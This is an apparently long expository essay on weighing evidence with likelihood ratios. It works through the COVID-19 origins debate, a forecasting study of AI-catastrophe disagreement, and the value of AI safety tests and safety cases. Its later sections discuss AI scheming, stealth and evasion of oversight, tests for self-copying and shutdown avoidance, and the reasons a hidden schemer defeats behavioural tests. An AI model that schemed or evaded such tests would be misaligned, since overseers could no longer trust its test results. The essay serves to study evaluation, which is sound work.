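Someone who says that an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance is usually reporting the result of a model, and the model may be wrong. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure of the model behind Miller's figure. In the other 1% of cases, something the analyst has missed makes a market cluster certain even after a leak. The probability of the cluster after a leak is then

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101

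If the cluster is also certain under an animal origin, the ratio is about 99 instead of 10,000. A more extreme claim would hardly change this, since 1 in a million and 1 in a billion would both give a ratio of about 100. To get a ratio well above 100, the analyst needs better reasons to trust the model.

Lund and Iyer's juror did the same calculation with a DNA match, an example Wilf also uses. Weissman gives an example from his own work on the virus's genetic code. He first estimated that a natural virus would have only a 1 in 1,500 chance of encoding part of the furin site as this one does, assuming the site resembled the rest of the virus. But there was evidence that the site had arrived as a single insertion, and for such insertions the chance was more like 1 in 50.

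The ceiling on the likelihood ratio depends on how often the model fails and how likely the cluster is when it does. Weissman lists six conditions that must hold for the market cases to be very strong evidence, such as a fair search and no improper editing of the data. He says the ratio can't be higher than the odds that all six are true. That limit is too strict, because a cluster at this particular market could still be surprising if one of the conditions failed. If the chance of failure is 10%, and the chance of the cluster given failure is 1 in 20, failure adds 0.005 to the probability of the cluster. The ceiling is then 200, compared with 9 under Weissman's rule.

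Too much allowance for error also leads to absurd results. Alexander imagines 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, each extremely unlikely. Someone who allows for error by being only 99% sure that each one is false would give the sunrise a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Like any other probability, the allowance needs evidence, such as the rate at which laboratories report false matches. No such record exists for arguments about where pandemics start, so Alexander's division by 5 was, as he says, a blind adjustment.

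Wilf also proposed a check that doesn't require choosing an allowance. If an analysis has a ratio of 10,000 for a leak and another of 10,000 for an animal origin, at least one of them is probably too large. One of the two hypotheses is false, and by Turing's result the ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1. A correct ratio can therefore favour a false hypothesis by 10,000 or more at most once in 10,000 times. Alexander found that his own list had large ratios on both sides, and reduced some of them.

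### Tempered numbers against extreme ones

Wilf blamed the defeat partly on having made such allowances when Miller had not. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he writes that Rootclaim deliberately avoided extremely low probabilities for the evidence under an animal origin. When the judges couldn't tell which side was right about an item, they chose a number between the two sides' figures, which favoured the side with the more extreme figure.

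Wilf's example was the furin site. He said he could have argued that it had only a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he used 1 in 20 to leave room for error. The market cases were entered at Miller's figure of 1 in 10,000. If we take only these two items and assume that each is certain under the hypothesis it favours, the result depends on which debater allows for error.

| Treatment of the two claims | Furin site, for a leak | Market cases, for animals | Result |
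|---|---|---|---|
| Only Wilf makes an allowance | 20 | 10,000 | 500 to 1 for animals |
| Neither does | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 to 1 for a leak |
| Both allow a 1% chance of error | 100 | 99 | About even |

So Wilf is right that a side that tempers its numbers can lose to one that doesn't, even when its evidence is no weaker. This gives advocates a reason to exaggerate, and it gives judges a reason to ask both sides for the likelihood ratio if the model is right and, separately, the chance that the model is wrong.

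This may not have decided the debate. Both judges treated the calculation as secondary. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning first and doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren reached the same verdict by intuition and by calculation. Alexander thought Wilf's evidence "fell apart on cross-examination" while Miller's held together, and he wasn't convinced by Wilf's specific objections to the market argument. Wilf also hadn't defended the one-in-a-million figure in a way that let the judges see whether it deserved the same allowance as Miller's.

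The published comparison was also unfair to Miller. Before publishing, Alexander replaced Wilf's figures with more moderate ones at Wilf's request. Miller made no such request, so the comparison set Wilf's adjusted figures against figures Miller had given as a joke. Alexander later apologised to Miller for this.

### Coincidences chosen afterwards

Many of the ratios in the debate began with someone noticing a coincidence. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19*, a forum essay that favours an animal origin, uses a pack of cards to explain why this is dangerous. Four cards of the same value turn up in a row in about one shuffle in 425. If you had named this pattern beforehand, it would be some evidence that the dealer had stacked the pack. But if you search the shuffled cards for anything odd, many patterns would catch your attention, and the chance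 of finding at least one is far higher than 1 in 425.

The same thing happens with a virus that has 50 independent features. If each has a 1 in 50 chance of looking suspicious, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. Finding one is therefore very weak evidence, and an analyst who picks it out and gives it a ratio of 50 overstates it. The right calculation uses the probability of finding any equally striking coincidence, which is hard to estimate when nobody listed the possible coincidences in advance.

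The essay applies this to the 2018 grant proposal, which seems damning. Nobody has counted how many other laboratories had submitted, published or discussed similar plans, so we can't say how surprising it would be for a natural outbreak to start near a laboratory with such a plan. The essay also objects to treating the furin site as a 1 in 800 event on the grounds that about 800 related viruses lack one. People study this virus because it caused a pandemic, and viruses that cause pandemics are likely to have some rare feature that helps them spread.

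Evidence for the market has the same weakness. The essay gives a deliberately bad argument that the city has at least 1,000 busy indoor places and two separate jumps from animals both led to the same one, so the chance of this after a leak is one in a million. A virologist had photographed raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, at the market in 2014 as an example of where a pandemic might start. Wilf points out that people found this photograph by searching afterwards, and nobody knows how many other places the same scientists had photographed.

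The order of discovery can help separate the stronger coincidences from the weaker ones. Alexander argues that the furin site needs no discount because people were already discussing a leak before anyone noticed the site. That removes the suspicion that someone invented the hypothesis to fit the site, but there is still the problem that people who already suspected a leak then searched the whole genome for anything unusual.

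### A ratio of 14,900 for a leak

After the debate, a more formal analysis by the economist Levin (2025), *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, confidently reached the opposite conclusion. It uses four factors to compare the accidental leak of an engineered virus with transmission from an infected wild animal. The factor for Wuhan is conditional on the outbreak having begun in China, and the two for the pattern of cases are conditional on it having begun in Wuhan.

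| Evidence | Ratio for a leak |
|---|---|
| The outbreak began in China | 2.3 |
| Within China, it began in Wuhan | 20 |
| Where and when people with no known link to the market fell ill | 27 |
| Where and when vendors inside the market fell ill | 12 |
| All four | About 14,900 |

Levin calls this overwhelming evidence for a leak, and suggests that international experts who called a leak "extremely unlikely" in 2021 meant odds of about 100 to 1 against it. Someone who started from those odds would end at 149 to 1 in favour, but would be counting some of the evidence twice, because those experts had already taken the market cases into account.

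The third factor comes from comparing two models of how the virus spread. One has extra transmission south-east of the Yangtze, on the institute's side, and the other has especially short-range transmission on the market's side. Weissman, who agrees with Levin that a leak is more likely, warns against taking the factor of 27 too seriously because the details of the models are somewhat arbitrary. He also thinks the ratio would be higher if Levin had allowed for how investigators searched for cases.

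Weissman also identifies an omission that favours a leak. Levin calculates how well each hypothesis explains the pattern of cases, but doesn't count the existence of a large early cluster at a market selling wild animals. The judges gave this evidence ratios of 1,000 and 2,000. Including it would reduce 14,900 to about 30 with Alexander's ratio of 500, or to about 750 with Weissman's ratio of 20. These figures are rough because the cluster overlaps with the data behind the last two factors, but they show that Levin and the judges disagree largely because they counted different evidence.

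The statistician Andrew Gelman gave a more general reason for caution in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis*. Asked whether a sensible person should now be convinced of a leak, he answered, "I don't know". He thought the likelihoods were a bigger problem than the priors, because analysts have to choose what counts as data and neither hypothesis is specified clearly enough to give the data a definite probability. Gelman hadn't examined the biology and wasn't criticising Levin's paper in particular. He still thought it reasonable to publish such analyses so that epidemiologists could criticise them.

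Weissman has used Alexander's own list in this way. Alexander's odds of 17 to 1 for an animal origin include a combined factor of about 2,200 from all the market evidence. Without it, the remaining factors favour a leak by 130 to 1. Capping the market evidence at 100 would leave odds of 1.3 to 1 for a leak, and reducing it to 20 would leave 6.5 to 1. This fairly shows how much the result depends on one number. But the 130 is also a product of disputed ratios, including those for the city and the furin site, and anyone who caps the market evidence should examine those ratios in the same way.

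### Official assessments

Official bodies have not settled the question either. In 2021, a joint investigation by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China reported that a leak was "extremely unlikely". In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin, but the group could not rule out a leak without information China had not provided. Weissman lists the FBI and German intelligence among the other bodies that lean at least somewhat towards a leak.

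In a paper due to appear in September 2026, Weissman quotes a CIA report that distinguishes a market origin from other animal origins. In the report, the most plausible natural explanation is isolated encounters with animals in secluded places. An agency with this view could give the market a low probability without thinking a lab leak much more likely.

These assessments give a conclusion and sometimes a level of confidence, but they don't list likelihood ratios. Levin notes that some also rely on secret information. So outsiders can't tell whether the CIA and the WHO's advisers disagree about the market cases, about the furin site or about evidence that only one of them has seen.

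## AI catastrophe: sceptics and concerned experts look for decisive evidence

The analysts in the COVID-19 debate chose their ratios after seeing the evidence, but people who disagree about future risks can say in advance which events would change their minds, and by how much. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, paid 22 people to do this for the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

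The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Eleven of the participants were sceptics, who had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting short-term events. The other eleven participants were concerned about the risk, and most were AI safety researchers or other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended or approved this group. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the results are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

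Researchers call this arrangement an adversarial collaboration. Opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would settle their disagreement. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

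### How far apart they ended

At the start, the median concerned participant put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. In percentage points, the gap fell by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell.

The result looks different in odds. The two medians began at 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, a factor of 333 apart, and ended at 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, a factor of 208 apart. In decibans, the gap fell by only 8%, from 25.2 to 23.2, and the sceptics' tiny move accounts for about two-fifths of that fall.

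Percentage points are more useful to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm is proportional to the probability. Odds show how much evidence still separates the two sides. At the start of the study, the median sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach 25%.

But odds can exaggerate differences between very small probabilities. The sceptics' final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of about 20,000. One sceptic multiplied an estimate by ten "with frankly very little in the way of logic", a change of 10 decibans, which is five times as large as the narrowing between the medians. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability is not always the best way to express it. A range would suit a forecaster who can't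 say whether the right figure is one in ten thousand or one in a million.

The debate itself may have changed few minds. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the political and public response to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were starting to react. Small changes are common in adversarial collaborations like this one. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had completed one, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

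### Value of information and value of discrimination

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, almost all with a deadline in 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". From these figures, the organisers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "no".

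The study's first measure, the value of information, is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Call the catastrophe U and a "yes" to the crux C. Then

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

where D[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D measures how much better the new probability p would score than the old probability q, on average, if p is right. A crux has a high value if it would change the forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. The study's worked examples use logarithms to base 10, so the unit is Turing's ban.

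Someone who is almost sure of the answer has little left to learn, so the study also divides each crux's value by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The median concerned participant's best crux had 5% of the value of knowing for certain, and the median sceptic's had 10%.

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect to be once they know the answer. The study adds D in both directions to measure their disagreement, which simplifies to

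disagreement = (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q)

This measure multiplies the gap in probability by the gap in log-odds, so it combines both ways of comparing the medians. By this measure, the medians moved 27% closer during the study. The value of discrimination is the current disagreement minus the average disagreement after the question is answered, with the average weighted by a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a "yes". It is negative if they expect the answer to increase their disagreement.

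### What would move each side

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a typical best crux for each side. A concerned forecaster who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, taking the odds from 1 to 3 to about 1 to 15, a likelihood ratio of 0.2. A "no" would raise it to 29.7%, a ratio of about 1.3. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% finds a question for which a "yes" would raise the estimate to 3.4% and a "no" would lower it to 0.4%, with ratios of about 3.5 and 0.4 respectively.

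The concerned forecaster's 6.2% and the sceptic's 3.4% come from different cruxes, so they don't show that one event would bring the two almost into agreement. In the real questions, too, each side looks for different evidence. The ratios below are approximate because they compare each group's median estimate after a "yes" with its starting median.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Ratio for catastrophe, concerned | Ratio for catastrophe, sceptics |
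|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.0 | 10 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 1.2 | 10 |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger | 5% | 0.25% | 0.6 | 13 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.06 | 1.0 |
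| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A theoretical solution to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) would reduce the concerned experts' median estimate from 25% to 2%, but would not change the sceptics' median. Events that show AI doing harm, or becoming able to, would raise the sceptics' median about tenfold, but only to about 1%. Two such events with likelihood ratios of 10 and 13 would raise it to 12% if they were independent, but they almost certainly aren't, and the study didn't ask about combinations.

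War is the only event in the table to which both groups give the same ratio. It would double both groups' odds, so the odds would still differ by a factor of 333, but the gap between their probabilities would grow from 24.9 to 39.8 percentage points. Evidence can bring two people closer in odds only if they give it different ratios. Searching for cruxes therefore means looking for events that the two sides would interpret differently, in a way that brings their odds closer.

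The ratios are also unstable. Participants answered the question about two disasters twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The concerned experts' median estimate rose to 37% in the quick answers, a ratio of 1.8, but fell to 17% in the slower ones, a ratio of 0.6. Individual answers to the slower version ranged from 6% to 90%. A disaster might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting in time.

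### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

In the pair that the study uses to represent the median, the sceptic starts at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%.

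| Answer | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in points | Factor between their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 148 |
| Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 199 |
| No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 123 |

The compromise probability of a "yes" is 22%, and the expected disagreement falls by about 5% on the study's measure. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a gap of 21.5 percentage points, although averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7. Measured in decibans, the crux narrows the gap by less than 2%.

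Only a "no" narrows the disagreement between this pair. If years pass and evaluators don't find these abilities, the concerned participant becomes less worried and the sceptic's view hardly changes. A "yes" would push the two further apart. The median sceptic would react much more strongly to a "yes", raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gives that result only a 1% chance.

Sceptics can't consistently think that any crux is likely to raise their estimate by a large factor. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because their possible future estimates, weighted by probability, must average 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to share one question that would close most of the gap, because if they did, they would already disagree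 less.

### Questions from conditional trees

The study may also have missed better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. A conditional tree arranges these events in branches, with a new probability of extinction depending on whether each event happens. It is a simplified version of the Bayesian networks that Fenton and colleagues used for the Simonshaven killing.

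The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight forecasters rated them, and McCaslin and colleagues compared some of them with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The best question overall, with a 2050 deadline, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. It was 6.3% as informative as certainty would be, compared with 0.3% for the best question from the websites.

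This is good evidence that asking people what would change their minds produces more useful questions than selecting popular ones. But the websites' questions set a low standard, since the sites' users weren't trying to find signs of extinction risk. The result also depends on eight people, who were relatively sceptical as a group and made many of their judgements quickly. It measures how much they expected to change their minds, not how much they did. Even the best question leaves more than 90% of the uncertainty unresolved.

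### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two groups had misunderstood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different events later, or reasoned differently about the world in general.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other side's own list. The sceptics stressed how many things must go wrong and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The concerned group stressed that alignment is hard and progress is fast. But repeating an argument is a fairly weak test of understanding, and some participants still felt misunderstood.

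Different expectations about the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement, since even the best shared crux closes about 5% of the gap. Expectations about the longer term, and about which harms are likely, explain much more. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

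| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Factor between their odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Any of six very bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The six outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Most of the gap between the two groups disappears when the question covers more kinds of harm, and most of the rest disappears when the period is extended to 1,000 years. The sceptics are therefore not confident that AI will turn out well. Some of the agreement over the longer period may be shared ignorance, because people who have no idea what will happen tend to give middling probabilities.

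### Priors or theoretical arguments

The fourth explanation, different ways of reasoning, may mean that the groups have different priors. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group starts from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Or the groups may assign different likelihood ratios to the same theoretical arguments, such as the argument that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

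*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical priors must agree once their conclusions are common knowledge. The 22 participants knew each other's estimates and still disagreed, which seems to favour the first reading. But the theorem also assumes that everyone is rational and that everyone knows this, and each group doubted the other's reasoning.

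The final estimates are consistent with both readings. Suppose two people both start at odds of 1 to 999, and one gives the theoretical arguments a likelihood ratio of 333 while the other gives them a ratio of 1. They end at 25% and 0.1%. Two people who both give the arguments a ratio of 10 also end at 25% and 0.1% if they start at odds of 1 to 30 and 1 to 9,990. Participants in the study were not asked what they had believed before hearing the arguments.

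Their answers about future events are more informative. If the groups differed only in their prior for catastrophe, they should give the same likelihood ratio to each new event, as they do for war. But the concerned group responds most to a theoretical solution, and the sceptics to demonstrations. This supports the view that the concerned group gives theory more weight than the sceptics do.

The pattern may have other causes. The concerned group would have chosen the panel that judged the theoretical solution, so the sceptics' ratio of 1 may partly reflect distrust of the judges. Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. "Catastrophe" is also a composite hypothesis. About half of the sceptics' small risk of extinction came from people deliberately misusing AI, which a solution to alignment might not prevent. For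 the concerned group, misuse made up only a few per cent of the risk. Misuse could explain a ratio of 0.5 for the sceptics, but not 1.

The groups also organised the argument differently. Sceptics tended to list the steps needed for extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list what must go right for humanity to survive. Four steps at 20% each give a 0.16% chance of extinction. Four safeguards that each have a 70% chance of working give a 24% chance that they all work. Multiplying is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. If an AI has already become far more capable than people and turned against them, the remaining steps are more likely than they look when considered separately. Raising three of the sceptic's four steps to 50% changes the answer from 0.16% to 2.5%.

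*Why They Disagree* (2025), which used language models to analyse debates about AI risk, found little disagreement over moral values and traced the disputes to different views of the limits of human rationality. Facts may therefore help resolve them. A theoretical argument has a high likelihood ratio only if equally convincing arguments are rare when the predicted disaster isn't coming. The ratio can't exceed 2 if half of all harmless technologies attract such an argument, but it could be as high as 50 if only one in 50 does. Researchers could estimate this rate from past predictions about new technologies. As a related test, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people who trust such arguments forecast more or less accurately in other fields.

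Different priors must still account for some of the gap, but they don't easily explain why the groups respond to different kinds of evidence. A difference in how much weight the groups give to theory explains that better, although distrust between them makes it hard to measure how much this difference contributes to the gap.

### A crux settled early

Most of the questions can be answered "yes" early, but "no" only at the end of 2030. One asked whether AI would be responsible for solving either the Collatz conjecture or an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so its proof with AI in November 2026 appears to settle the question, although a panel makes the final ruling.

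The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics' forecast by a ratio of 2. Neither group expected a "yes" to matter much. It would lower the median concerned estimate from 25% to 20%, a ratio of 0.75, and raise the median sceptic's from 0.10% to 0.12%, a ratio of 1.2. The institute doesn't appear to have published a new survey of the 22 participants, so nobody can yet say whether their estimates moved as predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether their own forecasters' estimates do so as questions reach their deadlines from 2030.

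Other short-term results count against the sceptics. The institute recruited them from its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. The You On AI Field Guide, a reference website, reports that the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress on AI benchmarks that occurred. Experts underestimated it too. These results suggest that the sceptics underestimated how fast AI would advance, but they are weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would try to harm people, or succeed.

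The study already gives some reason to doubt that people change their minds as they say they will. The median concerned participant said that their estimate would fall to 18% if the US government adopted at least five of 12 proposed AI policies, a likelihood ratio of about 0.7. But one concerned participant went from 60% to 30% during the study, a ratio of 0.3, partly because of a few months of greater public and political attention. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate such predictions as bets on their reputations, with scorecards to encourage them to honour the results.

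### Finding no sign of scheming

In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a probability of about 25% that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming, meaning they would secretly work against their developers while appearing to cooperate. He also explained how future evidence would change that estimate.

If a clear sign would be evidence of scheming, finding none must be evidence against it, as with the pump alarm. The table shows how far the estimate would fall from 25% under some assumed detection and false-alarm rates.

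| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Ratio for no clear sign | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.8 | 21% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.56 | 16% |
| 80% | 0% | 0.2 | 6% |

With a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, there is a 20% chance of seeing a sign, which would raise the estimate from 25% to 62.5%. The other 80% of the time, the estimate would fall to 15.6%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 25%, the same as the starting estimate. Someone who would move to 62.5% after a sign but stay at 25% without one expects their estimate to rise on average, and should have raised it already.

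One sceptic in the 2023 study noticed this problem in their own forecast. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they immediately multiplied it by ten.

The detection rate is the hard part, because a scheming AI would try not to reveal itself. If 40% of schemers never gave a clear sign, no number of tests could bring the ratio below 0.4 or Greenblatt's 25% below about 12%.

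## AI safety tests: how much a clean result counts

Greenblatt's estimate concerned future AIs, but developers already have to decide what a clean test result shows about a particular model. An unsound model here is one with a specified dangerous property, such as a tendency to scheme. Suppose 90% of sound models and 5% of unsound ones pass a safety test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18 in favour of soundness. If the developer starts with a 20% probability that the model is unsound, a pass raises the odds of soundness from 4:1 to 72:1 and lowers the probability that the model is unsound to about 1.4%.

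Before the test, the chance that the model is unsound and will also pass is 20% × 5% = 1%. The 1.4% is slightly higher because it is the unsound share of only the 73% of models that pass. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 95/10 = 9.5 in favour of unsoundness, which raises the probability that the model is unsound from 20% to 70%, so about three in ten of the models the developer blocks are sound.

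The value of a pass depends mostly on what share of unsound models the test misses. Reducing that share from 5% to 1% would raise the ratio from 18 to 90, whereas passing every sound model would raise it only to 20. Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* that a developer would need a ratio of about 20 to rule out scheming. He argues that behavioural red-teaming, a search for inputs that make the model misbehave, might provide a ratio of about 2.

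Testers can measure the 5% only on flaws they know about. The test may be unable to detect the flaw in this particular model, in which case an unsound model is as likely to pass as a sound one.

| Chance that the test can't register the flaw | Unsound models that pass | Ratio for a pass | Probability of unsoundness after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 6.7 | 3.6% |
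| 30% | 30.5% | 3.0 | 7.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 1.9 | 12% |

Repeating the test can't remove the doubt about whether it can detect the flaw, just as searching longer for Flight 447 could not have detected beacons that had stopped working. If there is a 10% chance that the test can't detect the flaw, no number of clean results can raise the combined likelihood ratio above 10.

### Claims and counterclaims

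Some AI developers now present test results as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other industries have written safety cases since the 1970s. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to build and check them.

Bloomfield and Rushby structure each case as a tree, in which the main claim rests on smaller claims and the smallest claims rest on evidence such as test results. They want the steps between claims to be deductive wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Most of the doubt is then about whether the evidence justifies the smallest claims.

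Bloomfield and Rushby judge how much evidence supports a claim from the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, which are the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim's negation, or counterclaim, is true. Their example is a test oracle, the means by which engineers decide whether a program's output in a test is correct. The claim is that the oracle is sound, and the evidence is that the engineers validated it extensively on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed a little since then, and the validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the new ones. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value unless the engineers learn more about the requirements and the oracle.

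That is correct if the new requirements are the only thing that could make the oracle unsound. But suppose 30% of unsound oracles were faulty from the start, and validation would have exposed 90% of those. The probability of a clean validation is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73% for an unsound oracle and 100% for a sound one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The clean validation is therefore weak evidence that the oracle is sound, and its strength depends on what the counterclaim includes.

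### Three measures of confirmation

Philosophers have proposed many formulas, called confirmation measures, for how strongly evidence E supports a claim C. Three well-known ones are

Good: log [P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C)]

Kemeny and Oppenheim: [P(E given C) − P(E given not C)] ÷ [P(E given C) + P(E given not C)]

Keynes: log [P(C given E) ÷ P(C)]

Good's measure is the weight of evidence that Turing used. The measure by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the evidence favours neither side. The one associated with the economist John Maynard Keynes compares the claim's probability before and after the evidence. The table applies all three to the claim that an AI model is sound, with a prior probability of 80%.

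| Test result | Likelihood ratio | Good, in decibans | Kemeny and Oppenheim | Keynes, in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 18 | 12.6 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| Pass on a weaker test, which 45% of unsound models also pass | 2 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Failure on the original test | 0.105 | −9.8 | −0.81 | −4.3 |

The pass scores low on Keynes's measure because the claim was already probable. Evidence can multiply a probability of 80% by at most 1.25, so no result could score more than 1 deciban. If the prior probability of soundness were 20%, the same pass would score 6.1 decibans. The measure is therefore a poor choice for an expert whose readers have different priors.

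Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure doesn't have this problem. For a likelihood ratio of L it equals (L − 1)/(L + 1), so it always ranks evidence in the same order as Good's. But it gives strong and very strong evidence similar scores, such as 0.89 for a ratio of 18 and 0.999 for a ratio of 1,800. Analysts also can't add the scores of independent items of evidence, as they can with decibans.

In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating these numbers. They think grades such as low, medium and high bring significant benefits, because even an informal assessment makes engineers consider the counterclaim. The engineers may then notice that the evidence is irrelevant, as with the oracle, or look for evidence that the claim is false. This helps counter confirmation bias, a particular danger for people whose job is to argue that a system is safe. When several items of evidence depend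 on each other, however, Bloomfield and Rushby find it useful to try a range of probabilities and see how the result changes.

Grading each claim as "high" can hide how doubt accumulates across a case. If a case needs ten independent claims and each has a probability of 95%, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby assess confidence in the whole case separately from whether its logic is sound.

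### Six reviewers and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) presented Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*. They tested the model for two abilities they consider prerequisites for scheming. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about the setting the model is running in, and stealth is the ability to get around oversight. They argue that a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on 11 tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, so they concluded that it almost certainly could not cause such harm by scheming.

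*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft, but had little other involvement.

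Two members of the team weighed the test results. They asked whether the tests measured the ability reasonably well, whether the results reliably showed that the model did badly, and how strongly this supported the claim that the model would lack the ability in deployment. For each claim, they considered whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They then chose one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, or disconfirmation.

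| Question | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tests measure the ability? | Moderate | Weak |
| Did the model do badly on them? | Moderate | Moderate |
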